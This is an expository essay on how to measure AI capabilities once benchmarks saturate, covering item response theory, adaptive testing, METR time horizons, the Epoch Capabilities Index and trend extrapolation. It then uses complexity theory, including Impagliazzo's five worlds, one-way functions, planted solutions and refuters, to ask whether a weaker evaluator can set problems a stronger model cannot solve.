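When a model answers every question on a test, the evaluator learns that it is at least as able as the test required, but not how much more it can do. Even before that point, the evaluator learns less and less from each answer. Item response theory, a branch of statistics best known from exams for people, shows how quickly this happens. It places ability and difficulty on one scale. In the simplest version, a test-taker with ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

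*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *b*))).

If a test-taker's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. Statisticians estimate abilities and difficulties together from a record of who answered which questions correctly. An evaluator can therefore learn that a question is hard without being able to answer it, as long as the answer key is right.

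The information an answer provides about ability is *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the chance of success. This is greatest, at 0.25, when *P* is 50%, and close to zero when success or failure is almost certain. The standard error of the ability estimate, which measures its typical error, is 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

Suppose that a test has 50 questions, all of difficulty 3:

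| Ability | Chance on each question | Expected mistakes | Standard error | Chance of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 25 | 0.28 | almost 0% |
| 5 | 88% | 6 | 0.44 | 0.2% |
| 7 | 98% | 0.9 | 1.06 | 40% |
| 9 | 99.8% | 0.1 | 2.85 | 88% |

The test can measure ability somewhat above its hardest question, because a model at that level still makes a few mistakes. But at ability 7, the estimate depends on whether the model makes zero, one or two mistakes. To measure that model as precisely as a model with ability 3, the evaluator would need about 708 questions of difficulty 3. Harder questions are much more efficient. Adding ten questions of difficulty 7 to the original 50 would halve the standard error to 0.54.

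A perfect score gives no finite estimate of the model's ability, because a higher assumed ability always makes 50 correct answers more probable. It also sets no upper limit, but the evaluator can still set a lower one, because a model with an ability below about 5.8 would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score.

An error in the answer key can hide this problem. If the key is wrong on one of the 50 questions, a model that can answer everything will score 49. The formula converts this score into an ability of 6.9, with a 95% range from about 4.9 to 8.9. The evaluator would then report an upper limit that came entirely from the error.

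The formula also predicts performance on questions that are not on the test. For example, a model with ability 5 should solve 12% of questions of difficulty 7. This assumes that harder questions require more of the same ability, which the evaluator can't check without testing the model on some of them.

### Choosing questions to suit the model

Evaluators can save effort by asking each model only questions near its own level, as some computerised school tests do. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied this method, called adaptive testing, to language models in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They first used the results of 102 models to estimate the difficulty of the questions in six benchmarks, along with each question's discrimination, *a*, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The chance of success then depends on *a*(*θ* − *b*), and the information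 becomes *a*²*P*(1 − *P*).

The test then proceeds in steps:

1. Estimate the model's ability from its answers so far. Every test starts with the same question.
2. Calculate how much information each unused question would provide at that ability.
3. Ask the question that would provide the most.
4. Update the estimate and repeat, until the budget runs out or the standard error is small enough.

Adaptive testing usually follows a correct answer with a harder question and a wrong answer with an easier one. Hofmann and colleagues tried the method on six language models, using versions saved at different stages of training. On MMLU, the general knowledge exam, it gave steadier results than random selection while using a fiftieth as many questions, and it better predicted how the models would rank on a related benchmark. The advantage was largest for short tests. With ten questions per benchmark,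 adaptive testing reduced the average error in predicted rank from 20 places to 10. With 500 questions, it reduced the error only from 9.1 to 8.3.

The method also avoided most faulty questions. Random sets of 100 MMLU questions averaged 0.75 known labelling errors, compared with 0.01 for adaptive sets. Stronger models are often no better than weaker ones at matching a wrong answer key, so these questions tend to have low discrimination and the method rarely selects them.

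Item response theory can delay saturation a little. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, one model's share of correct answers stopped rising consistently in the last 30% of its training, but its estimated ability kept rising. The estimate gives more weight to the questions that still separate strong models from weaker ones.

But adaptive testing can't supply questions harder than those in the pool. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the questions none of the 102 models answered correctly all get effectively the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test soon gives a stronger model these questions, but it can't rank them by difficulty. It also can't separate the hard questions from the broken ones, because every model has failed both. The evaluator has to update the difficulties with results from newer models, which is possible only after those models exist.

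### Measuring ability in hours

METR's time horizon uses human working time as its measure of difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Skilled people attempt the tasks, typically about four times each, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve of the form

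log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, and *α* and *β* are numbers chosen to fit the results. This is item response theory with human time in place of an estimated difficulty. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which the curve crosses 50%, which is 2^(*α*/*β*).

The horizon is not the time the model itself works, and the model doesn't have an even chance at every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

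Repeated attempts at the same task are less useful because their outcomes tend to match. METR runs each model six times per task. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that all six runs succeeded or all six failed in 83% of cases. The fitted curves would have implied about 60% if the runs had been independent. The precision of a time horizon estimate therefore depends mainly on how many different tasks lie near the model's limit.

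METR had few such tasks for the best models. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This narrowed the intervals, but models soon caught up. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end was roughly half the estimate in both cases, but the upper end rose from about twice the estimate to more than five times. An evaluator who wants to rule out that a model can do a task needs the upper end. Cotra attributes the uncertainty to the small number of very long tasks and to their human completion times, which are more often guesses.

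Even a precise 50% horizon would not show where a model almost always fails. Suppose each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. A model with a 12-hour horizon would still complete 5% of tasks that take about 230 hours, or nearly six working weeks. METR's longest tasks at the time took about 30 hours.

In May 2026, METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and noted on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Choices in the analysis also matter more near this limit. METR (2026) had earlier corrected a mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less.

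### How far the human times can be trusted

A time horizon can't be more accurate than the human times used to calculate it. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR lacked valid human measurements for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead. METR also thinks its measured times are probably too long for ordinary work, because the people it hires don't know the project as well as an employee would. A 2-hour task is better understood as one that would take a new hire two hours.

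*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how errors in the human times would affect the models' horizons. METR's analysis treats each time as exactly known, and allowing for uncertainty widened the models' intervals by 14%. If the times are all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could become anything from about 5 to 28 hours. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because the people who failed would have needed longer than those who succeeded.

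The growth rate was much less sensitive. The doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts every model's horizon by the same factor. But METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are for an average expert. This bias could also change the growth rate, but ErnestScribbler could not test for it without more data from METR.

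METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead allowed the relationship to be curved and estimated its shape from the results of 26 models. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On all 12 measures, their method predicted results on tasks it had not been fitted to better than METR's straight line did.

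The correction mainly affects older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves almost coincide. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the straight line to continue for tasks longer than those in METR's collection. If week-long tasks are little harder for AI than day-long ones, a model that can only just complete day-long tasks may already be able to complete week-long ones, and an evaluator who extends the line will set the upper limit too low. If difficulty rises more steeply than the line implies, the limit will be too high. The time humans take may also be a poor guide to difficulty outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work by METR in which it barely predicted whether models could answer questions about videos.

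### The longer tasks of November 2026

Nguyen and Fithian thought it would be difficult to extend the measure beyond 30 hours. A month later, METR published results with longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also "getting harder to measure".

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks as far longer by METR's estimates, and some as more open-ended. The exponential growth continued on tasks that software can check. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. Models did worse on tasks that required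 judgment. They scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, and METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

The new tasks raised the ceiling, but keeping it above what models can do will take a lot of human work. If the length of tasks models can manage doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year. If a model can now manage 40-hour tasks, next year's model may manage 400-hour ones. Timing people on 30 tasks of that length, with four attempts at each, would take 48,000 hours, or about 24 years of full-time work. METR will probably have to estimate most of these times, and estimated times are already one of the main weaknesses of its longest tasks.

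METR can also use tasks that have no maximum score. In a speedrun, for example, a better model can always try for a faster time, so the task can still separate models that would all pass an ordinary test. In September, before its fuller study of AI research at Anthropic, METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable work. It based this judgment mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic, including an interview with a researcher. But a faster time on one task does not set an upper bound on what the model can do on others.

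### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index, made by Epoch AI, uses item response theory to combine results from many benchmarks. It fits one capability score for each model, and a difficulty and a discrimination for each benchmark, to the published results. Benchmarks can be linked if some of the same models have taken them. If older models took benchmarks A and B, and newer ones took B and C, the results on B link A to C. The index can then compare an old model that fails everything on C with a new one that gets everything right on A.

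With this method, an evaluator can keep measuring after any one benchmark saturates if a harder one is available. The scale still ends near the hardest benchmark in the collection, so if a model scored close to 100% on all of them, the estimate of its ability would again have no reliable upper limit.

The index also assumes that one number can describe a model well enough across all the benchmarks. This becomes a problem near the top of the scale, where only a few unsaturated benchmarks determine the scores. If most of them test mathematics and programming, a higher score mainly means better mathematics and programming. An evaluator who needs to know whether a model can plan a laboratory experiment may learn little from that score.

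A model can score high on the index and still fail at work that people do every day. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on the index. A model with a modest overall score could also be unusually good at one dangerous task.

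Unlike a time horizon, an index score has no everyday unit. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a trade-off of combining so many benchmarks. Some forecasters convert the scores into hours by fitting a line between the index and METR's time horizons, then using that line to estimate time horizons for models METR has not measured. The gaps Naam found between benchmarks and daily work depend on such a conversion, so errors in the index, the human times or the fitted line may account for part of each gap.

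### Extending a trend

An evaluator can also estimate a new model's ability from the progress of earlier models, without asking the new model any hard questions. The estimate assumes that progress will continue at the same rate and that the new model is a typical successor. It also depends heavily on which years the evaluator uses to calculate the rate.

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, which is a little more than threefold growth a year. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that they were now growing about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computation. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November still amounts to tenfold growth a year.

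Opus 4.6 provides a rough check of the two rates. Starting from its 12 hours in February, the slower rate predicts 24 hours by September and the faster one about 48. GPT-6 Astra, which was available by September, was reported at a working week, or about 40 hours, which is closer to the faster prediction. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecast is at least as uncertain as the measurement it starts from. Two doublings would turn the interval for Opus 4.6 into 21 to 264 hours, and the unknown growth rate adds more uncertainty.

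Progress can also speed up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to the research probably caused most of the acceleration. An evaluator who relied on the earlier trend would have underestimated later models. If AI is speeding up its own development, past growth rates will become less reliable guides to future progress.

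A trend also provides little evidence about how far one model may depart from it. METR's hard tasks failed to set an upper bound for Mythos 5, and METR found the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. But if Mythos 5 had been far above the trend, those tasks might not have shown how far.

### Learning from solved questions

Two models may solve the same task differently. One may go straight to the answer, while the other tries several wrong approaches first. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether such differences can predict how models will do on harder questions.

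The experiment recreated saturation with old results. For each half-year, the researchers took the three best models from the preceding half-year and called a question saturated if all three had solved it. They applied item response theory to the remaining questions to measure each new model's ability. The prediction methods were given only transcripts in which the new model had solved a saturated question, so they could not use its mistakes. The main test covered 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, with questions in science, mathematics, programming and cybersecurity.

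In the most successful method, a language model compared pairs of transcripts and judged which came from the more capable model. Comparisons with earlier models of known ability then placed the new model on the ability scale. The average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores, so the typical error on the scale was about 0.5 instead of 1.2. Scoring transcripts one at a time, or measuring features such as their length, was not reliably better than the baseline.

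The baseline is easy to beat, however, because it assumes that every new model has the average ability of the models from the previous half-year, and new models are usually better. A baseline that extended the trend would have been a harder test. The improvement was also statistically clear only in programming and cybersecurity.

Encouragingly for measurement above the ceiling, the method's errors did not grow as new models moved further beyond the strongest earlier model, at least over the range in the experiment, while the errors of every other method did. But this result depends on a stable relationship between a model's working and its ability, and that relationship changed in early 2025. The first reasoning models were much better at mathematics than the judge's comparisons suggested, and the method underestimated the five in the test by 2.1 to 3.0 units. On the simple scale from the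 50-question example, a model that seemed to have a 10% chance of answering a question correctly would have had a 48% to 69% chance. Hiding the models' reasoning from the judge only about halved the squared error, so the longer transcripts were not the whole cause.

The method failed to beat the baseline in four of ten half-yearly comparisons in mathematics and science. An evaluator could recalibrate the method after each change in how models work, but would need new hard questions to detect the change.

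Outside evaluators may also lack the reasoning that the method uses, because developers of closed models usually don't release it. Removing the reasoning from transcripts made the squared error three to four times as large in programming, cybersecurity and science. Even without the reasoning, the comparisons beat the baseline on programming for all six closed models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

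## Can a weaker party in principle set problems that a stronger one cannot solve?

Every method of measuring a model beyond the range of a test eventually needs harder questions, and a weaker evaluator may have to set questions that it can't answer. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation problems require, has an idealised version of this task in which the setter and the solver are both computer programs and the solver has more computing power. Theorists ask which problems the setter can produce that the solver can't solve.

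### Problems that are easier to check than to solve

Checking a completed Sudoku takes a minute or two, but completing one may take an hour. Complexity theorists describe such gaps by how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. They call an algorithm efficient, or polynomial-time, if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. For an input of length 100, an algorithm that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000, whereas one that takes 2^*n* steps needs about 10³⁰.

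P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient algorithm can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that an efficient algorithm can check. For example, "does this Sudoku have a solution?" is in NP, because a completed grid proves that the answer is yes. Every problem in P is also in NP.

The standard example of a problem in NP is satisfiability. The input is a formula whose variables can be true or false, such as

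(*a* or *b*) and (not *a* or *b*) and (*a* or not *b*).

The question is whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. Here the answer is yes, because the formula is true when *a* and *b* are both true. If the formula also required (not *a* or not *b*), none of the four combinations would work. With 1,000 variables there are 2^1000 combinations, far too many to try. Any problem in NP can be efficiently translated into a formula of this kind that is satisfiable exactly when the answer to the original problem is yes. An efficient algorithm for satisfiability would therefore solve every problem in NP efficiently, and P would equal NP.

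Nobody has published a proof that P and NP differ or that they are equal. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that in November 2026 he was 96% confident that they differ.

Even if P and NP differ, the setter may have no hard problems to use. Every efficient algorithm for satisfiability would then fail on some formulas, but those might be so rare that nobody ever finds one. A setter needs average-case hardness, which means an efficient way to generate problems at random so that every efficient algorithm fails on a substantial share of them. Whether P ≠ NP implies average-case hardness in NP is a major open question, according to Bogdanov and Trevisan's *Average-Case Complexity* (2006).

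Leonid Levin's 1986 definition of "easy on average" reflects a contest between a setter and a solver. It requires that the share of problems that take the solver more than *T* steps fall at least as fast as some fixed inverse power of *T*. If the share is 1/√*T*, for example, a problem that takes more than a million steps turns up about once in a thousand tries. A setter who generates problems at random must do more work to find harder ones, so the setter's advantage is always limited.

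### Professor Grouse and young Gauss

According to a well-known story, a teacher told his class to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, and the young Carl Friedrich Gauss found the answer almost at once. In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, Impagliazzo (1995) invents a sequel in which the teacher, Professor Grouse, becomes obsessed with humiliating Gauss by setting him problems he can't solve. Grouse wants to show the class the answer afterwards, so he needs problems with short solutions that are easy to check, i.e. problems in NP. Impagliazzo assumes that Gauss is faster than Grouse by some polynomial factor, which makes Grouse the weaker evaluator.

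How well he can do depends on questions that mathematicians have not settled. Impagliazzo describes five possible worlds:

| World | What is true there | What Grouse can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or nearly so | Nothing |
| Heuristica | NP contains hard problems, but it is easy on average | Find hard problems, but only at great cost |
| Pessiland | NP is hard on average, but one-way functions don't exist | Pose hard problems without knowing the answers |
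| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography doesn't | Pose hard problems and know the answers |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists | Also share the answers in public without Gauss learning them |

In Algorithmica, Gauss can turn any efficient method of checking an answer into an efficient method of finding one. Grouse has to be able to check the answer, so Gauss can solve any problem Grouse sets.

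In Heuristica, Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss can't solve in a day, and a year to find one that Gauss can't solve in a month. An evaluator with much more time than the model could still succeed. Impagliazzo adds that hard problems might arise from a chain of research questions. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and each solution suggests the next problem. If the first problem takes time *T* to think up, it takes 2*T* to solve. Reaching the second problem therefore takes 3*T* in total, and solving it takes another 6*T*. The time triples at each step, so the tenth problem takes almost 20,000 times as long to solve as the first.

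In Pessiland, Grouse can quickly produce problems that Gauss cannot solve, but Grouse cannot solve them either. Evaluators who use open research problems, such as the Erdős questions in *FrontierMath Erdős*, are in a similar position. They can check a solution if a model finds one, but if it doesn't, they may not know whether one exists.

Minicrypt has one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse on typical inputs. Grouse picks a secret *x*, computes *y* = *f*(*x*), and asks Gauss for any input that gives *y*. Grouse can then show the class *x*. In Cryptomania, two people can also agree on a secret while others listen to everything they say. Grouse and his favourite pupil could agree, in front of the class, on a problem that both can answer and Gauss can't. Two testing institutes could likewise agree on a solved problem through a channel that the tested model can read.

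Nobody has proved which of these worlds we live in. Impagliazzo thought ours looked most like Cryptomania, and *Lecture 23* (Sudan, Andoni and Sidiropoulos, 2007) also calls that world the most believable. But Impagliazzo warned that confidence in public-key cryptography came only from people's failure to break it, and he called its existence "fragile at best".

### Why solved hard problems need one-way functions

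Multiplying prime numbers is the best-known candidate for a one-way function. A pupil can multiply 1,009 by 2,003 on paper to get 2,021,027. Someone who sees only the product and divides it by each prime in turn will need 169 divisions to find a factor. With two 300-digit primes, long multiplication takes about 90,000 one-digit multiplications, but trying the primes in turn would take more than 10²⁹⁶ divisions.

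A setter can plant a solution by choosing primes first and then publishing their product. The setter then knows the factors even without being able to factor the product. Some factoring methods are much faster than others, so the problem is hard only if even the fastest is too slow for numbers of that size.

Any program that generates hard problems together with their solutions must contain a one-way function. Such a program makes random choices *r* and uses them to build a problem and its solution. Let *g*(*r*) be the problem it builds. Computing *g* is easy, because the program is efficient. Now suppose that Gauss can reverse *g*:

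1. Grouse runs the program with random choices *r* and gives Gauss the problem *g*(*r*).
2. Gauss finds some choices *r*′ that lead to the same problem.
3. Gauss runs Grouse's program with *r*′ and reads off the solution.

Gauss's solution may differ from Grouse's, but it is correct, because the program always pairs a problem with a valid solution. So if Gauss can't solve the problems, he can't reverse *g*, which makes *g* a one-way function. Conversely, Grouse can use any one-way function to plant solutions, as he does in Minicrypt, so hard problems with planted solutions exist exactly when one-way functions do.

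The argument assumes that the evaluator computes the answer. An evaluator may instead learn it by observation, for example from a laboratory experiment with unpublished results. A model can't recover that answer by reversing a program. But such a question tests whether the model can predict the experiment's result, and the evaluator has to pay for the experiment.

### When planted solutions are easy to find

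Planting makes the answer key correct, but it doesn't make the problem hard. *On Generating Solved Instances of Computational Problems* (Abadi, Allender and colleagues, 1990) gives an example with satisfiability. The setter secretly chooses a value for every variable, then writes many clauses, each of which joins three randomly chosen variables with "or". Each variable in a clause may have "not" in front of it, so the clause has eight possible versions, seven of which are true under the secret values. The setter picks one of those seven at random.

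Counting is enough to reveal the secret, even though this method seems to hide it well. In four of the seven versions, a given variable appears in the form that the secret values make true, and in the other three it appears in the opposite form. A variable that occurs in 700 clauses will therefore appear in the true form about 400 times and in the false form about 300 times. If there are enough clauses, a solver that sets each variable to match its more common form will very probably recover the whole solution.

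A more careful setter might require every clause to contain at least one true form and at least one false one. The two forms then occur equally often, but a solver with enough clauses can find the secret by counting pairs of variables. Abadi and colleagues also discuss a scheme in which the setter publishes a list of numbers and the sum of a secret subset. A more sophisticated algorithm solves almost all of these problems if the numbers are large enough. In each case, a setter who tried only the obvious methods would have thought the problems much harder than they were.

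Setters can improve a weak scheme by attempting the problems and discarding any they solve. Abadi and colleagues prove that this works in principle. If one generator of problems with known solutions defeats every efficient solver a fixed share of the time, another can defeat every efficient solver as close to always as the setter likes, though perhaps only at certain problem sizes. Humanity's Last Exam filtered its questions in a similar way, and the filter favoured questions with wrong answer keys. Planted problems avoid this bias as long as the generator works correctly, because the setter builds each problem around its answer.

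### Problems that are sure to have a solution

In Pessiland, Grouse also may not know whether a problem he can't solve has a solution, so he can't tell whether Gauss failed or the problem was impossible. The impossible River Crossing puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* raised the same difficulty. In *Average-case Complexity Through the Lens of Interactive Puzzles*, Pass and Venkitasubramaniam (2020) ask whether a setter who poses only solvable problems has to make them easier.

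The setter can guarantee a solution by planting one, or by choosing a kind of problem that always has one, even if the setter doesn't know it. For example, any ten different whole numbers below 100 form 1,023 non-empty groups, and no group adds up to more than 990, so at least two groups must have the same total. With 100 different numbers of 28 digits, two groups must still have the same total, but there are about 10³⁰ groups to compare.

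Pass and Venkitasubramaniam prove that if NP is hard on average, there are also hard problems that are guaranteed to have solutions. Either one-way functions exist, in which case the setter can plant solutions, or some kind of problem that always has a solution is hard on average. So the setter can pose a hard problem that he knows is solvable even in Pessiland, where NP is hard on average but one-way functions don't exist. The theorem has a small gap because it assumes hardness at all large input sizes but guarantees it only at infinitely many of them.

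Part of the proof removes unsolvable questions without identifying them. Suppose each question is a string of *k* bits, and at most a share 1/*n* of the questions have no answer. The solver first names *k* strings. The setter then announces a random string, and the solver may combine it with any one of the *k* strings to get a question to answer. If the solver's strings are random, the chance that all *k* resulting questions are unanswerable is at most (1/*n*)^*k* for any given announcement. There are only 2^*k* possible announcements, so if *n* is greater than 2, some choice of strings gives the solver an answerable question for every announcement. The game stays hard because the extra choice helps the solver by at most a factor of *k*.

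This version takes three messages. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam show that if one-way functions don't exist, the setter can send the random string first and let the solver reply with everything at once. The result is a single question that always has an answer.

They also study longer exchanges, in which the setter sends random challenges and anyone can tell from the record who won. Hard puzzles with a fixed number of rounds exist only if hard puzzles with a single question and answer also exist, so adding a fixed number of rounds doesn't help. If the number of rounds grows with the size of the problem, hard puzzles exist under what is probably a weaker assumption. A setter in Heuristica might therefore be able to defeat Gauss with a long series of challenges, even though no efficient way of generating single questions would work.

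### Using an algorithm to find its own mistakes

A setter who knows exactly how the solver works can do more. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007) prove in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case* that if an efficient algorithm for satisfiability sometimes errs, a setter who has a description of the algorithm can efficiently produce at most three formulas, at least one of which the algorithm gets wrong. The result holds whether or not P equals NP. If P and NP differ, every efficient algorithm for satisfiability makes mistakes, so the result applies to all of them.

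Call the algorithm *B*. The proof first builds a search procedure, *S*, that uses *B*'s yes-or-no answers to look for a solution:

1. Run *B* on the formula. If *B* answers no, *S* answers no.
2. If *B* answers yes, set the first variable to false and then to true, and run *B* on the two resulting formulas.
3. If *B* answers no to both, stop and report all three formulas.
4. Otherwise, keep a value for which *B* answered yes, and repeat with the next variable.
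5. When every variable has a value, check the result. If the formula is true, answer yes and give the values. If it is false, report it as a mistake, because *B* had answered yes.

The formula (*a* or *b*) and (not *a* or *b*) and (*a* or not *b*) shows why step 3 always catches a mistake. If *a* is false, the formula reduces to "*b* and not *b*", which can't be true. If *a* is true, it reduces to "*b*", which is true when *b* is. Suppose *B* answers yes to the original formula and no to both reduced ones. These answers are inconsistent, because a satisfiable formula must stay satisfiable for at least one value of *a*. Here *B* is obviously wrong about "*b*". With thousands of variables, the setter might not be able to tell which answer was wrong, but would know that at least one was.

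*S* never answers yes by mistake, because it checks the solution. But *B* can avoid contradicting itself by answering no too often. If it wrongly answers no to the original formula, *S* also answers no and reports nothing. To catch such mistakes, the setter writes down a statement about *S* itself:

"There is a satisfiable formula of length *n* for which *S* does not find a solution."

The statement "*S* fails to solve some satisfiable formula of length *n*" is in NP, because a checker given such a formula and its solution can test the solution and then run *S* to confirm that it fails. The setter can therefore translate the statement into a formula, *F*, that is satisfiable exactly when the statement is true. If P ≠ NP, the statement is true for infinitely many lengths *n*, because no efficient procedure decides satisfiability correctly at all large sizes.

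The setter now runs *S* on *F*. If the statement is true, every possible outcome reveals a mistake:

- ***S* reports a contradiction.** *B* is wrong about at least one of the reported formulas.
- ***S* answers no.** *B* must have answered no to *F*, which is satisfiable, so *F* is the mistake.
- ***S* answers yes.** The solution to *F* spells out a satisfiable formula *x* on which *S* fails. The setter runs *S* on *x*. It can't answer yes, so it either reports a contradiction, or answers no because *B* wrongly answered no to *x*.

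Suppose again that *B* wrongly answers no to the small formula with *a* and *b*. That formula and its solution prove the statement for their length, so *F* is satisfiable. If *B* answers no to *F*, that is a second mistake. If *B* answers yes and its later answers are consistent, *S* will find a formula on which *B* fails, possibly the small one. The setter doesn't need any skill at satisfiability, because *B* either solves *F*, and its answers lead the setter to a mistake, or fails to solve *F*, which gives the setter a mistake directly.

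Gutfreund and colleagues prove a similar result for algorithms that make random choices, as language models usually do, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

### What the setter needs to know and do

A refuter is a procedure that finds inputs on which a given algorithm gives wrong answers. *Constructive Separations and Their Consequences* (Chen, Jin and Williams, 2024) generalises the 2007 result to several classes of problems that are probably harder than NP. But a refuter is much less useful to an evaluator than a hard exam would be.

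This construction works against only one algorithm, *B*. The formula *F* describes *B*'s computation, so another algorithm may handle it correctly. *B*'s developer can also add the right answers for the published formulas to the program, which creates a new algorithm and forces the setter to start again.

The setter must also be able to run *B*, usually for longer than *B* would run on a problem of the original size. It therefore needs more computing time than the solver, though it can be less skilled. Suppose *B* takes *n*² steps on a formula of length *n*. *F* has to describe those steps, so its length is at least about *n*², and *B* then takes at least about *n*⁴ steps on it. For *n* = 1,000, that is a trillion steps instead of a million.

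The theorem guarantees mistakes at infinitely many sizes, but not at every size, and the setter doesn't know which sizes will work. If *B* makes no mistakes at the chosen size, *F* may be unsatisfiable, and *B* is then right to answer no. The setter can't tell this from a mistake without knowing whether *F* is satisfiable. Gutfreund and colleagues therefore ask for a "dream-breaker", which would produce both a formula on which the algorithm fails and a solution that proves the failure. They point out that dream-breakers exist if one-way functions do. So a setter who wants to prove the solver wrong must again plant solutions.

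The theorem is compatible with Heuristica, where problems are easy on average however Grouse generates them. In Heuristica, Gauss can find an algorithm that does well once Grouse has fixed his way of generating problems. The theorem covers the case where Gauss fixes his algorithm first, which lets Grouse design problems that defeat it. An evaluator who tests a finished model is in this second situation, as long as the model can't adopt a new method during the test.

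A setter with slightly more than polynomial time doesn't need to know the solver's algorithm. Gutfreund and colleagues describe a generator that picks a program at random from a slowly growing list, runs it, and uses the output as a problem. For any efficient algorithm, a suitable refuter eventually appears on the list, so the algorithm errs on some share of the generated problems. That share may shrink as the problems grow, because the list gets longer.

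An evaluator may know that a solver has too few resources for a task and still have no easy way to find a question it gets wrong. Suppose an algorithm has to decide whether a long string of bits contains mostly ones or mostly zeros, and the majority exceeds half by a small margin *ε*. Mathematicians have proved that it must look at about 1/*ε*² bits to be reliable, so an algorithm that looks at far fewer will err on some strings. Yet Chen and colleagues show that a simple enough method for finding those strings, called a refuter, would prove that P ≠ NP, which no one has yet done.

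### From infinite families to one model and one test

These theorems describe how difficulty grows over an infinite family of problems, so none of them shows that a particular model can't solve a particular problem. For any finite test, there is an efficient program that gets everything right, because it can contain a list of the answers.

The theoretical boundary between easy and hard can also mislead at practical sizes. An algorithm that takes *n*^100 steps counts as efficient, but needs 10^100 steps for an input of length 10. One that takes 2^(*n*/100) steps counts as inefficient, but needs only 1,024 for an input of length 1,000. Even in Algorithmica, Grouse might therefore have problems to set that Gauss couldn't solve in his lifetime. In *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026), the cryptographer Nicky Mouha similarly says that if P = NP,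 almost all cryptography would be breakable in theory, but not necessarily in practice. Conversely, Abadi and colleagues warn that their own hard problems may appear only at sizes too large to use.

A language model also fits the theory poorly. It can read and write only a limited amount, so an evaluator can defeat it with a long enough problem. Defeating it this way reveals little about its skill, as the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi showed. An evaluator could not realistically build the 2007 refuter for a large model either. A model that uses all of its 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each token, so a formula describing just one token's computation would be far too long for the model to read.

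The argument about planted solutions still applies to individual problems of a fixed size, because it doesn't depend on infinite families of problems. If a model can work out the random choices behind a particular problem, it can run the generator and solve that problem. If the generator is correct, the answer key is correct at every size, no matter how weak the evaluator is. But the evaluator can't conclude from this that the model will fail to find the solution at the chosen size.

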